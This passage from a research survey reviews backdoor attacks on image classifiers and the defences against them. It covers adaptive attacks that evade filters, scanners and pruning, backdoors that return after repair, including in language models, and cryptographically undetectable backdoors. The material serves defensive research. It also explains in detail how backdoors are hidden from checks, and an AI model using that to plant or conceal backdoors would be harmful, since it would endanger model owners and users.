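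On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, no attack exceeded an ASR of 5%, so there was no working backdoor to repair. Zhang and colleagues also failed to plant a backdoor that would make a model label trains as road. Its ASR was 1%, which they attribute to the small number of trains in the training data.

RePAIR may not suit a defender who wants to check a model before using it. It identifies the attacker's two classes from a contradiction that appears when the trigger is present, so a pool of entirely clean photographs would probably reveal little. Images collected while the model is in use could include triggered ones, but only after an attack has begun. RePAIR also selects only one pair of classes. Lan and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model label cars, people and sidewalks as road, with an ASR of 86%, and correcting one of these pairs would presumably leave the other two in place.

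Brosch and Maag did not test RePAIR against an attacker who knows about it. RePAIR depends on earlier layers still representing the car as a car, which would give such an attacker a clear target. They also do not report run times. The backdoor stays in the model, so the correction must run on every image. On DeepLabV3+, it repeats the last part of the network whenever RePAIR marks a pixel.

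## What can an attacker who knows the defence do?

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same reasoning applies to backdoor defences, whose methods are usually public.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, criticised the designers of earlier backdoor defences for implicitly assuming that attackers would not know about the defence. Designers of defences against adversarial examples had made the same mistake, and informed attackers had already bypassed many of those defences.

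Attackers must plant a backdoor before the defender starts work, so they have to guess which scan or repair the defender will use, and it may be one that doesn't exist yet. This disadvantage is smaller against an input filter, because the attacker can still choose which images to submit once the model is in use.

### What an adaptive test requires

In an adaptive test, researchers identify the assumption that makes a defence work and design an attack to break it. Testing many well-known attacks is no substitute, because they may all leave that assumption intact. The researchers should state what the attacker controls and knows, confirm that the attack succeeds when there is no defence, and check that it breaks the assumption. Otherwise, the defence may appear to work only because the attack was badly designed.

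*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* describes a defence that examines training images with both the suspect model and CLIP. It also describes two adaptive attacks, one aimed at each model. One model may catch an attack that evades the other, so a full test of such a defence also needs an attack designed to evade both at once.

A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. About 58% of the papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the researchers tried to break the defence.

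### Attackers who control training

Many filters, including Activation Clustering, assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the model. A cat stamped with a white square and labelled "airplane" has fur, while a real airplane has wings, so the model should represent them differently. Spectral signatures, another such filter, removes the images that lie furthest out along the main direction in which a class varies.

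Tan and Shokri trained models to respond to the trigger while hiding this difference. They poisoned 5% of the training images with a small white square and tested two networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Against an ordinary backdoor, spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data, and the ASR after retraining on the remaining images was at most 1.5%. Against the adaptive backdoor, the defence left 47% to 69% of the poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was between 90% and 97%.

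Activation Clustering did little better, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender would always discard the right cluster. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor but between 74% and 96% for the adaptive one.

These results depend on the defender using the attacker's model to inspect the data. A defender who trained a new model on the same images would presumably see the usual clusters, because the attacker hid them through the original model's training, not through the images. The attack therefore suits a dishonest contractor who trains the model better than a stranger who can only post images online.

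An attacker who controls training can also undermine pruning. Liu and colleagues assumed that backdoor channels have low activity on clean images, but they recognised that an attacker could train a model to survive pruning, so they recommended fine-tuning as well. A related method in Neural Cleanse prunes the channels whose activity changes most when the reconstructed trigger appears.

Tan and Shokri tested this form of pruning and made the defender's task easier by supplying the real trigger. On one GTSRB model, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about eight points. Against a backdoor designed to resist it, pruning deleted useful channels first, so accuracy collapsed while the ASR rose. On a CIFAR-10 model with a more general adaptive backdoor, pruning removed the backdoor only after accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. Pruning also failed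 against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of network and dataset.

### Attackers who control only data

An attacker can also design poisoned images that don't form a separate cluster when the defender trains the model. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoned data that makes a model rely on the trigger and the ordinary content of the image together. The model then can't use the trigger as a simple shortcut, and its representations of poisoned and clean images overlap.

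Adaptive versions of a patch attack and the Blended attack were tested on CIFAR-10 against four filters. SCAn and SPECTRE are newer filters that also look for separate clusters. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images each filter removed, with the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining, also as a percentage, in brackets.

| Filter | BadNets patch | Adaptive patch | Blended | Adaptive Blended |
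|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (99.9) | – (97.5) | – (89.0) | – (76.5) |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 (1.3) | 10.0 (93.1) | 53.8 (58.6) | 13.3 (62.0) |
| Activation Clustering | 100.0 (1.1) | 0.0 (97.5) | 0.0 (87.8) | 0.0 (76.0) |
| SCAn | 99.1 (1.0) | 0.0 (97.5) | 0.0 (87.8) | 0.0 (78.2) |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 (0.8) | 0.0 (94.8) | 96.4 (5.7) | 6.9 (69.0) |

The effect of adaptation is clearest for SPECTRE, which removed almost all the poison from both ordinary attacks but almost none from the adaptive ones. Activation Clustering and SCAn already missed the ordinary Blended attack, so their failure against its adaptive version can't be attributed to adaptation.

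Qi and colleagues still found some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to look for the best dividing line. A better filter might be able to exploit that difference.

An attack designed to beat one kind of defence can be weak against another. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested pivotal tuning against both adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. With only 500 trusted images, it cut both attack success rates to 0%, while fine-tuning with weight decay left them at 45% for the Blended version and 12% for the patch.

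Data-only attackers can also break the assumption that the trigger is small. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse against a range of triggers on CIFAR-10. The defence cut the ASR of a BadNets patch from 100% to 3.9%, but left an ASR of 86.5% for a faint wave pattern spread across the image and 81.6% for the image-warping attack WaNet. Neither attack was designed specifically to beat Neural Cleanse, but an attacker who knew how it works would have good reason to choose one of them.

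*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different faint pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which breaks the assumption that an attacker targets only a few classes. Poisoning 0.62% of the training images gave an average attack success rate of 94%. Two scanners, BARBIE and MM-BD, classified every backdoored model as clean, and the input filter STRIP had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing.

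Lin and colleagues also tried three repairs with 1% of the training data. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD all left ASRs between 65% and 88% across three poisoning rates. Fine-pruning and NAD had also left high ASRs on ImageNet in tests of much older attacks, so their failure here is weaker evidence that this attack is strong. The attack was not tailored to any one defence, so these results don't show what a tailored version could do.

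### Poison that the model learns slowly

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and several later defences assume that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones. A trigger is a simple, repeated pattern, so the loss on images that contain it should fall early in training. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested ABL against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. ABL reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets patch to 3%, but left the rate above 99% for three other attacks. Slower learning of the poisoned examples could explain these three failures, but so could poor settings.

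*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026) directly tests a defence against an informed attacker. The defence adds a separate branch to the network, which is meant to absorb the backdoor early in training. An attacker who knows this would try to make the network learn the poison more slowly, so that the main branch absorbs it instead. On CIFAR-10, such an attack had a success rate of 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it.

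This is a good result for the defence. It may mean that the separate branch works even when the model learns the poison slowly, or only that the attack didn't slow the learning enough. An attacker with another way to slow the learning might do better.

### Durability against being noticed

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that researchers exaggerate the threat from poisoned data by testing scans and repairs separately. More poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, and less poison does the reverse. A defender who both scans and repairs therefore makes it harder for the attacker to find an amount of poison that gets past both.

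They measured durability as the ASR left after repair, with their usual two-point limit on lost accuracy. To measure how noticeable a backdoor is, they built a scanner that repairs a copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. The comparison helps filter out patterns that would fool almost any network of this kind.

The table shows the results for BadNets. The last column is an estimate of how many backdoored models the scanner would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, assuming the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

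| Dataset | Poisoned images | ASR | Scanner AUROC | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 | 32% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 | 8% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 | 80% |

On ImageNet, an effective attack is easy to detect. The trade-off between effectiveness and stealth is much milder on CIFAR-10, where 20 poisoned images give an almost perfect attack success rate and the scanner would still miss about two thirds of the backdoored models. Adding more poisoned images beyond that barely made the backdoor easier to detect.

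Poisoning more images also makes a backdoor only modestly more durable. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model with pivotal tuning lowered its accuracy by about one point with 10 poisoned images and by nearly two points with 2,000.

Lukas and Kerschbaum then attacked their own defences. Their data-only attack kept an ASR of at least 35% after pivotal tuning, even with 5% trusted data, but the scanner detected it easily. They found no data-only attack that was both durable and hard to notice, which fits the trade-off. The 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues might be a counterexample, because it survived three repairs and evaded two scanners with little poison. However, those repairs and scanners were different, so settling the question would require testing the attack against pivotal tuning and the comparison scanner.

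### Attackers who control the weights

The trade-off weakens when the attacker controls the weights. An attacker who can only poison data controls what the model learns, but not where in the weights it is stored, which depends on the defender's training run. Pivotal tuning relies on this limit when it assumes that a working model without the backdoor has weights close to those of the backdoored one. An attacker who sets the weights can make that assumption false without adding any poisoned data that a scanner could detect.

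Lukas and Kerschbaum's second adaptive attack kept a success rate of at least 75% after pivotal tuning with 5% trusted data, and the scanner's AUROC was no higher than 0.66.

The low AUROC may have little to do with the attacker's control of the weights. The attack used an adversarially designed trigger, and a data-only attack with the same kind of trigger was almost as hard to detect, with AUROCs of 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet. Pivotal tuning cut the ASR of that data-only attack to about 1% with the same amount of trusted data. Controlling the weights therefore seems to have made the backdoor harder to remove more than it made it harder to detect.

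Access to the weights does not by itself let an attacker defeat every defence. Xie and colleagues tested an attack that replaces a small part of a trained network with one that carries the backdoor. Fine-pruning left its ASR at 100%, but Neural Cleanse reduced it to 1.2% and NAD reduced it to 2.2%. That attack was not designed against Neural Cleanse or NAD, whereas Lukas and Kerschbaum designed theirs to target a known assumption.

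An attacker who also controls the architecture can build the backdoor into it, where repairs to the weights won't remove it. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who controls training can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find, though Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that nobody knows how well those would survive a repair.

### How defenders have replied

Defenders can respond by making the backdoor easier to detect before they look for it. Li and colleagues use a few clean images to remove the ordinary task from a copy of the model, which should leave mostly the backdoor for existing tools to find. In their tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this step raised the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected from between 10% and 90%, depending on the attack, to 100%. It also raised the average AUROC of STRIP from 0.54 to 0.91.

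This approach makes no assumptions about the trigger's size or shape, but it does assume that the backdoor can survive when the model loses its ability to do the ordinary task. The attacks by Qi and colleagues tie the trigger to ordinary image content, so they might make the approach less effective. The best evidence comes from BaDExpert, an input filter that relies on the same idea.

BaDExpert makes two copies of a suspect model. It gently fine-tunes the first on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so that it loses its accuracy on the ordinary task but keeps the backdoor. It fine-tunes the second on the same images with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. When an image arrives, the filter measures the confidence each copy assigns to the original model's prediction. If the first copy assigns high confidence and the second assigns low confidence, the image probably carries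 a trigger. With 2,000 clean images, the average AUROC over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.99.

### BaDExpert's tests of itself

Xie and colleagues then ran seven adaptive tests on CIFAR-10. The ASR is the rate before the filter acts.

| Test | ASR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger that works only on certain classes | 99.3% | 0.975 |
| Adaptive Blended attack (Qi and colleagues) | 85.4% | 0.996 |
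| Adaptive patch attack (Qi and colleagues) | 99.4% | 0.992 |
| Different target for each class | 89.1% | 0.955 |
| Pattern that fools a model with no planted backdoor | 99.2% | 0.923 |
| Weakened trigger | 51.6% | 0.984 |
| Patch trigger tailored to BaDExpert | 73.5% | 0.870 |

The lowest AUROC in this table is 0.87, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the filter shows "considerable resilience". The two attacks by Qi and colleagues barely affected the filter, so tying the trigger to ordinary image content did not make the backdoor disappear along with the ordinary task.

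The tailored attack can evade detection better than its average AUROC of 0.87 suggests. The appendix shows that this average covers eight versions, four of which put less emphasis on evasion and were caught almost perfectly. The most evasive version, which a real attacker would use, reduced the AUROC to 0.57, close to guessing, with an ASR of 94.5%.

A tailored attack with a Blended backdoor, which the main table leaves out, weakened the filter even more. The filter's AUROC averaged 0.58 against this attack and fell to 0.36 against the most evasive version, which had an ASR of 96.7%. An AUROC below 0.5 means the filter usually rates triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones.

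Xie and colleagues deserve credit for designing and publishing an attack that defeats their own filter, BaDExpert. But only one of their seven main tests used an attack built specifically for BaDExpert, and that attack did the most harm. This suggests that the number of adaptive attacks in a paper is a poor measure of how thoroughly the defence was tested. People who have spent months on a defence also have little reason to keep improving an attack once they have made their point with it.

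Independent tests can find problems with a defence even when the attack has not been adapted to it. In BaDExpert's own ImageNet tests, the attack success rate after filtering was below 5%, but Abad and colleagues measured 57% using default settings.

### What adaptation costs the attacker

Some adaptive attacks need a lot of access. The attacker in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* has the whole clean dataset and knows which architecture the victim will train. Lin and colleagues also assume access to the training set and to a public model trained on similar images. Someone who can only post a few altered photographs online has neither the training set nor knowledge of the architecture, unless the victim uses a public dataset and a standard network.

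An attacker needs only the backdoored model, some clean images and the published method to tailor a trigger to BaDExpert, and doesn't need to change the model again. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker who built a private copy of the filter did about as well as one with the defender's own copy, so keeping the defender's copy secret would offer little protection.

The drop in attack success rate (ASR) from evading the filters varies widely. The adaptive patch attack by Qi and colleagues had an ASR only about two points lower than BadNets, but their adaptive Blended attack lost more than 12 points. Making the Blended version even harder to filter reduced its ASR further, to 56.5% at the extreme. The attacker couldn't make up the loss by adding more poisoned images, because the filters began to catch them again at around 1,000.

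Evading a defence can also make the model less accurate, or the trigger less reliable on a different kind of network. The attack meant to make the model learn the poison more slowly left the undefended model with 88% clean accuracy, about six points below the defended model on the same task, and a careful owner might notice the lower accuracy. With two poisoned images per class, the faint ImageNet triggers had an ASR of 72% on ResNet-18 but only 5% on a vision transformer, where eight images per class raised it to 75%.

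The triggers that beat BaDExpert had to be more visible. The most evasive ones covered the equivalent of about 60 fully opaque pixels, or 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with nine pixels for a 3 × 3 square. A person might notice such a trigger, but many deployed models process images that nobody looks at.

A dishonest supplier of finished models faces the fewest obstacles. The supplier already has the data, the weights and control of training, so the main extra requirement is computing time. Tan and Shokri's attack on pruning took more than 30 times as much additional training as their attacks on the filters, but that is still practical on networks this small. The supplier can also run every published scan and repair on the model before releasing it, and keep adjusting the backdoor until none of them detects or removes it.

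## Can a defender tell whether a repair has worked?

Researchers who test a repair planted the backdoor themselves, so they can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair. A defender has no trigger to stamp on test images, so they must rely on indirect evidence, mainly accuracy on the trusted clean set, the model's response to reconstructed triggers, and how far the weights have moved.

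### What a defender can measure

A defender can learn almost nothing about a backdoor from clean accuracy, and choosing the more accurate of two repaired models can mean keeping the one whose backdoor still works. Wei and colleagues tried two repairs on a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor. Plain fine-tuning left the backdoor almost intact and gave a clean accuracy of 92.8%, while distance-driven detoxification removed it and gave 92.3%.

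The change in accuracy is no more informative. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied the same defences to backdoored CIFAR-10 models and to matching models trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. SAU lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on models with a BadNets backdoor and by 2.7 points on the matching clean models. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of models attacked with WaNet, but it also raised that of the matching clean models by two points, because the training settings had left both undertrained.

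A defender can also run trigger inversion on the repaired model and look for a class with a suspiciously small trigger. If the search finds nothing, the backdoor may be gone or the search may have failed. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors designed to work only some of the time. It reports that Neural Cleanse picked out the target class in ordinary backdoored models but couldn't tell models with these weaker backdoors from clean ones. A partly successful repair might leave a model in much the same state, and an attacker could still exploit it. With an attack success rate of 5%, someone who submits 20 triggered images has a 64% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

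The defender can measure exactly how far a repair has moved the model's weights, but this distance is hard to interpret because scaling up the final layer increases it without affecting the backdoor. The distance needed also depends on the attacker. Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model so that the backdoor survives larger weight changes. As they strengthened this training, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor after FT-SAM rose from 18% to 55%. Distance-driven detoxification kept the ASR at about 1%, but a defender looking only at the distance wouldn't know whether the weights had moved far enough.

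A defender can plant a second backdoor, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did, and measure its attack success rate directly, but this backdoor may be much easier to remove than the attacker's.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

Most repairs have settings that trade accuracy against removal of the backdoor, and the defender can see only the accuracy. In distance-driven detoxification, putting more emphasis on clean loss increased accuracy by half a point but let part of the Blended backdoor survive, so a defender who tuned for the best accuracy would choose the worse repair.

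ANP, which deletes channels whose mask values fall below a threshold, has the same difficulty. BackdoorBench, a widely used toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, can try many thresholds on test data that includes triggered images and keep the one with the lowest ASR among those that reduce accuracy by less than a tenth. It can also use a fixed threshold. Of the two methods, a real defender can use only the fixed threshold.

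Wu and Wang argued that fixed settings are good enough. They found that, with a threshold of 0.2, changing ANP's other main setting, α, affected ASR similarly across three attacks, and ASR stayed low until α exceeded 0.5. But Wei and colleagues found that ANP left an average ASR of 33% over seven attacks, even with the threshold fixed at 0.4, which worked better in their tests than 0.2. The ASR was 5% for BadNets but 85% for Blended and 40% for the low-frequency attack.

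Xu and colleagues tested a third rule that a defender could follow, which is to prune as much as possible while losing less than a tenth of the original accuracy. They compared it with the search that uses the trigger. In the table, a backdoor counts as removed if its ASR is 5% or less.

| Attack | Removed, search with trigger | Removed, accuracy rule | Points lost on a clean model, search with trigger | Points lost on a clean model, accuracy rule |
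|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| WaNet | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Blended | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Low-frequency | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

The accuracy rule removed just as many backdoors. It also worked far better than the fixed threshold of 0.4 against Blended and the low-frequency attack, although the two papers used the same toolkit, network and poisoning rate. ANP can evidently remove these backdoors, but with the fixed threshold, pruning often stops too soon.

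The extra accuracy loss occurs mainly on clean models. On backdoored models, the two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs. On clean models they agreed in only 35 of 110, because the search had no backdoor to remove and often pruned very little, while the accuracy rule always prunes to the limit. Someone who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution should therefore expect to lose about six points of accuracy with ANP, rather than the two to four measured with the search.

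### Backdoors that survive a low ASR

Even a defender who somehow obtained the trigger and measured an ASR near zero couldn't be sure that the backdoor was gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired models with five methods and then trained them briefly on data that included a few poisoned images. The ASR rose quickly whichever method had been used, recovering to an average of about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST, a fine-tuning method that resets the final layer.

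Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so the few poisoned images weren't enough to teach the backdoor from scratch, and the repaired models must have retained some of it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ANP, SAU and BTI-DBF, a trigger-inversion repair, in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The ASR returned to more than 80% in most cases.

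Larger models can also regain a backdoor after repair. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate (ASR) after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a study of language models, five poisoned examples raised the ASR of a repaired model from 0% to 100% in one pass, while models that had never had the backdoor stayed at 0%.

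This is a practical risk for an owner who repairs a model and later fine-tunes it on data from an untrusted source. An attacker who can't influence later training has to change the input. Min and colleagues found that altered triggers raised the attack success rate on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on clean models.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, checked whether backdoors survive inside repaired models. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" compares the channels most affected by the trigger before and after repair. It is 1 for the original backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and it often stayed high after repair even when the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. They also altered the triggers, which raised the average ASR over six repairs by 77 points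 when the attacker could see the weights and by 43 points when the attacker could only query the model.

Those increases overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because the altered triggers also fooled clean models. Triggers altered with access to the weights succeeded 94% of the time on repaired CIFAR-10 models and 85% of the time on clean ones. The averages over four combinations of network and dataset were 79% and 62%. Much of the triggers' success therefore comes from acting as ordinary adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. The retraining results are stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the clean models resisted in those tests.

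A defender cannot use any of these tests to check a repair, because they all require the original trigger. The coefficient also requires a clean version of the model.

### Why a backdoor can return

Min and colleagues attribute the backdoor's quick return to repaired weights staying too close to the backdoored ones. They tested this by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions, a method Wei and colleagues also used to study fine-tuning. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For an ideal repair, which trains on correctly labelled images carrying the real trigger, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The ideal repair also resisted retraining, with an average ASR of 2% to 3% afterwards on CIFAR-10.

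The ideal repair differs from the others in more than distance, because it teaches the model directly to ignore the trigger. Better evidence comes from Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues designed to keep the repaired model from sliding back. PAM uses the clean images and the triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, and solves

minimise over W: loss at W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

where W₀ is the backdoored model's weights and W the current ones. At each update, PAM takes a step of size ρ back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and calculates the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the current weights, which pushes them further away.

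After retraining, the average ASR was about 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on TinyImageNet. BTI-DBF alone relies on the same reconstructed triggers and did not resist retraining, so PAM's extra step seems to matter. PAM lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on TinyImageNet. Min and colleagues varied ρ between attacks, but suggest choosing it by clean accuracy, which a defender can measure. PAM depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that this limits it against backdoors closely tied to the ordinary task.

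Moving the weights of one layer far from their backdoored values may not be enough to remove a backdoor. FST resets the final layer, yet its models recovered an ASR of 85% and had high backdoor existence coefficients. Resetting that layer seems to disconnect the backdoor while leaving much of it in the earlier layers. Wei and colleagues describe FST as a special case of their method, distance-driven detoxification, which also measures distance in the final linear layers, so it would be worth running the same retraining test on that method.

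### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) combines unlearning with pruning so that the backdoor doesn't return during the final fine-tuning. The method, LMR, first finds the target class by training the model to make errors on clean images until its accuracy is close to guessing. This suppresses the ordinary task more than the backdoor, so LMR picks the class with the highest average log-probability as the suspected target. Yang and colleagues report that this identified the correct class in every test.

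The unlearning stage then lowers the suspected class's score, or logit, on clean images of all other classes. If c is the suspected class and z the scores, the main penalty is

max(0, z_c − highest other score + m)

The penalty is zero only when class c scores at least m below the best alternative, and m is normally 3. Suppose a clean cat scores 6 for cat and 4 for airplane, and the white square adds 2.5 to the airplane score. The stamped cat then scores 6.5 for airplane, so the attack works. If unlearning lowers the airplane score on the clean cat to 3, the stamped cat scores only 5.5 for airplane, so the model labels it correctly. A trigger that adds 5 would still succeed unless training also weakened its effect.

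Yang and colleagues tested the margin on a BadNets backdoor, with a learning rate low enough that ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 93%. Adding the penalty cut the ASR to 70% with a margin of 1 and to 5% with a margin of 10. Adding another term that keeps the true class ahead of its closest rival cut it to 0.7%. Accuracy stayed between 96.2% and 96.4% in all these versions, so a defender couldn't have used it to tell the best from the worst.

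The unlearning stage leaves out clean images of the suspected class, and accuracy on that class falls to about the level of guessing. The model therefore needs more fine-tuning, this time with real airplanes included. That could strengthen the airplane score again and restore the link from the trigger. To prevent this, LMR prunes before it fine-tunes. It compares the final layer's weights for class c before and after unlearning:

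suspicion of feature j = |new weight from j to c − old weight from j to c|

The method cuts the final layer's connections to the features whose weights changed most during unlearning, and keeps them cut during fine-tuning. Pruning has to come after unlearning because those weight changes show which features to remove.

On CIFAR-10, LMR cut the average ASR over nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by half a point. The best competing method left an ASR of 3.4%. On ImageNet, LMR cut the average ASR from 94% to 0.7% with almost no loss of accuracy, though probably on only a small subset of the dataset. The reported percentages fit a test set of 1,200 images with 1,100 outside the target class, which suggests about a dozen classes. The unrepaired ResNet-34 models also reached 82% accuracy, well above the usual figure of about 73% for this network on all 1,000 classes.

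LMR also worked on backdoors that stay dormant until the owner compresses the model. One had an ASR of 0.4% in the original model and 99.99% after the owner compressed it by deleting half of it. Even a defender who had the trigger would have judged the original model safe. Applying LMR before compression reduced the later ASR to 1.5%.

The method needs little clean data. Yang and colleagues describe their usual set as 1% of the training data in one place and 1% of the test data in another, which would be 500 or 100 images for CIFAR-10. In a separate test with ten images, LMR still cut the ASR of two attacks to about 0.5%, though accuracy was higher with more images.

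LMR always flags one class as the suspected target, even in a clean model, and if an attack has several target classes, the repair could leave the others untouched. After repair, triggered images moved back towards their true classes in the model's internal representation, which suggests that LMR changes more than the final layer. But the pruned connections stay at zero only while LMR is running, so an owner who later fine-tunes the whole model on a few poisoned images could restore them. The main experiments don't include retraining on poisoned images.

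## Can any defence be guaranteed against an informed attacker?

A guarantee has to cover every attack that meets stated conditions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Experiments cannot establish one, because they only test the attacks someone thought to try. Researchers have proved some guarantees and shown that others are impossible, but the conditions of these proofs often exclude the networks and attackers that matter in practice.

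### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The hat then worked as a trigger, and adding it to other images pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". A dataset that nobody had tampered with might also contain many cats in hats, and a model trained on it would learn the same association.

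Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to classify an image as "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't tell a trigger from a natural feature. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. No scanner can work against every attacker without some information about the attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. The theorem doesn't rule out scanners that work in specific settings.

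### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Every defence therefore needs an assumption, such as a small trigger or a separate cluster of poisoned images. Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is harder for an attacker to break without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and define strength as

strength at k = (average output with k + 1 examples of the feature) − (average output with k examples)

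The output measures how firmly a model favours the given label on images with the feature. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.1 when the number of stamped training images goes from 100 to 101, the square's strength at 100 is 0.1. The assumption is that, at one chosen value of k, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every equally common feature by at least δ. A stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

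The defender doesn't know which features to measure, so the method trains many models on random halves of the data. For each training image, it fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which other images were in the half. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that a search over these formulas identifies exactly the poisoned images if

δ > 2pC × √ε × n^(1/4)

where p is the number of poisoned images, n the size of the training set, ε the formulas' average squared error and C a constant. The exact search is impractical and requires p, so they use an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

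The defence still worked well on CIFAR-10. In eight settings, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. But each experiment required training 100,000 models, which would take 69 days of computing even at one minute per model.

The assumption failed at first in one setting with 5% poisoning. The training subsets, each half the data, already contained so many stamped images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining images they knew to be poisoned. An informed attacker might choose the amount of poison to cause this failure.

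### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest contractor who trains the whole model can do more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about such an attacker. Both concern efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The first theorem covers testers who can only query the model. The attack uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker reads part of each image as a message and another part, perhaps the lowest-order bits of some pixels, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the label; otherwise, the classifier works as before.

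Finding a trigger by chance is practically impossible. If one random image in 2¹²⁸ had a valid signature, testing a billion images a second for a century would give about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding one. A cleverer search would require forging a signature. The theorem holds for any classifier if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.

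Someone who can read the weights might notice the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it, but they couldn't efficiently find an input that activates it. Trigger inversion therefore can't reconstruct a working trigger for this backdoor.

Fine-tuning can also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. The owner would probably find it suspicious that training had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

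### When the tester can see the weights

The second theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even a tester who sees the architecture, every weight and the training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof applies to two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are set at random and never trained. One uses cosine functions and the other uses ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero.

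The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. Adding that pattern to an input changes the model's answer. Anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can copy the pattern and use it on other inputs, which isn't possible with the signature backdoor. The paper leaves open whether the hidden pattern can survive further training.

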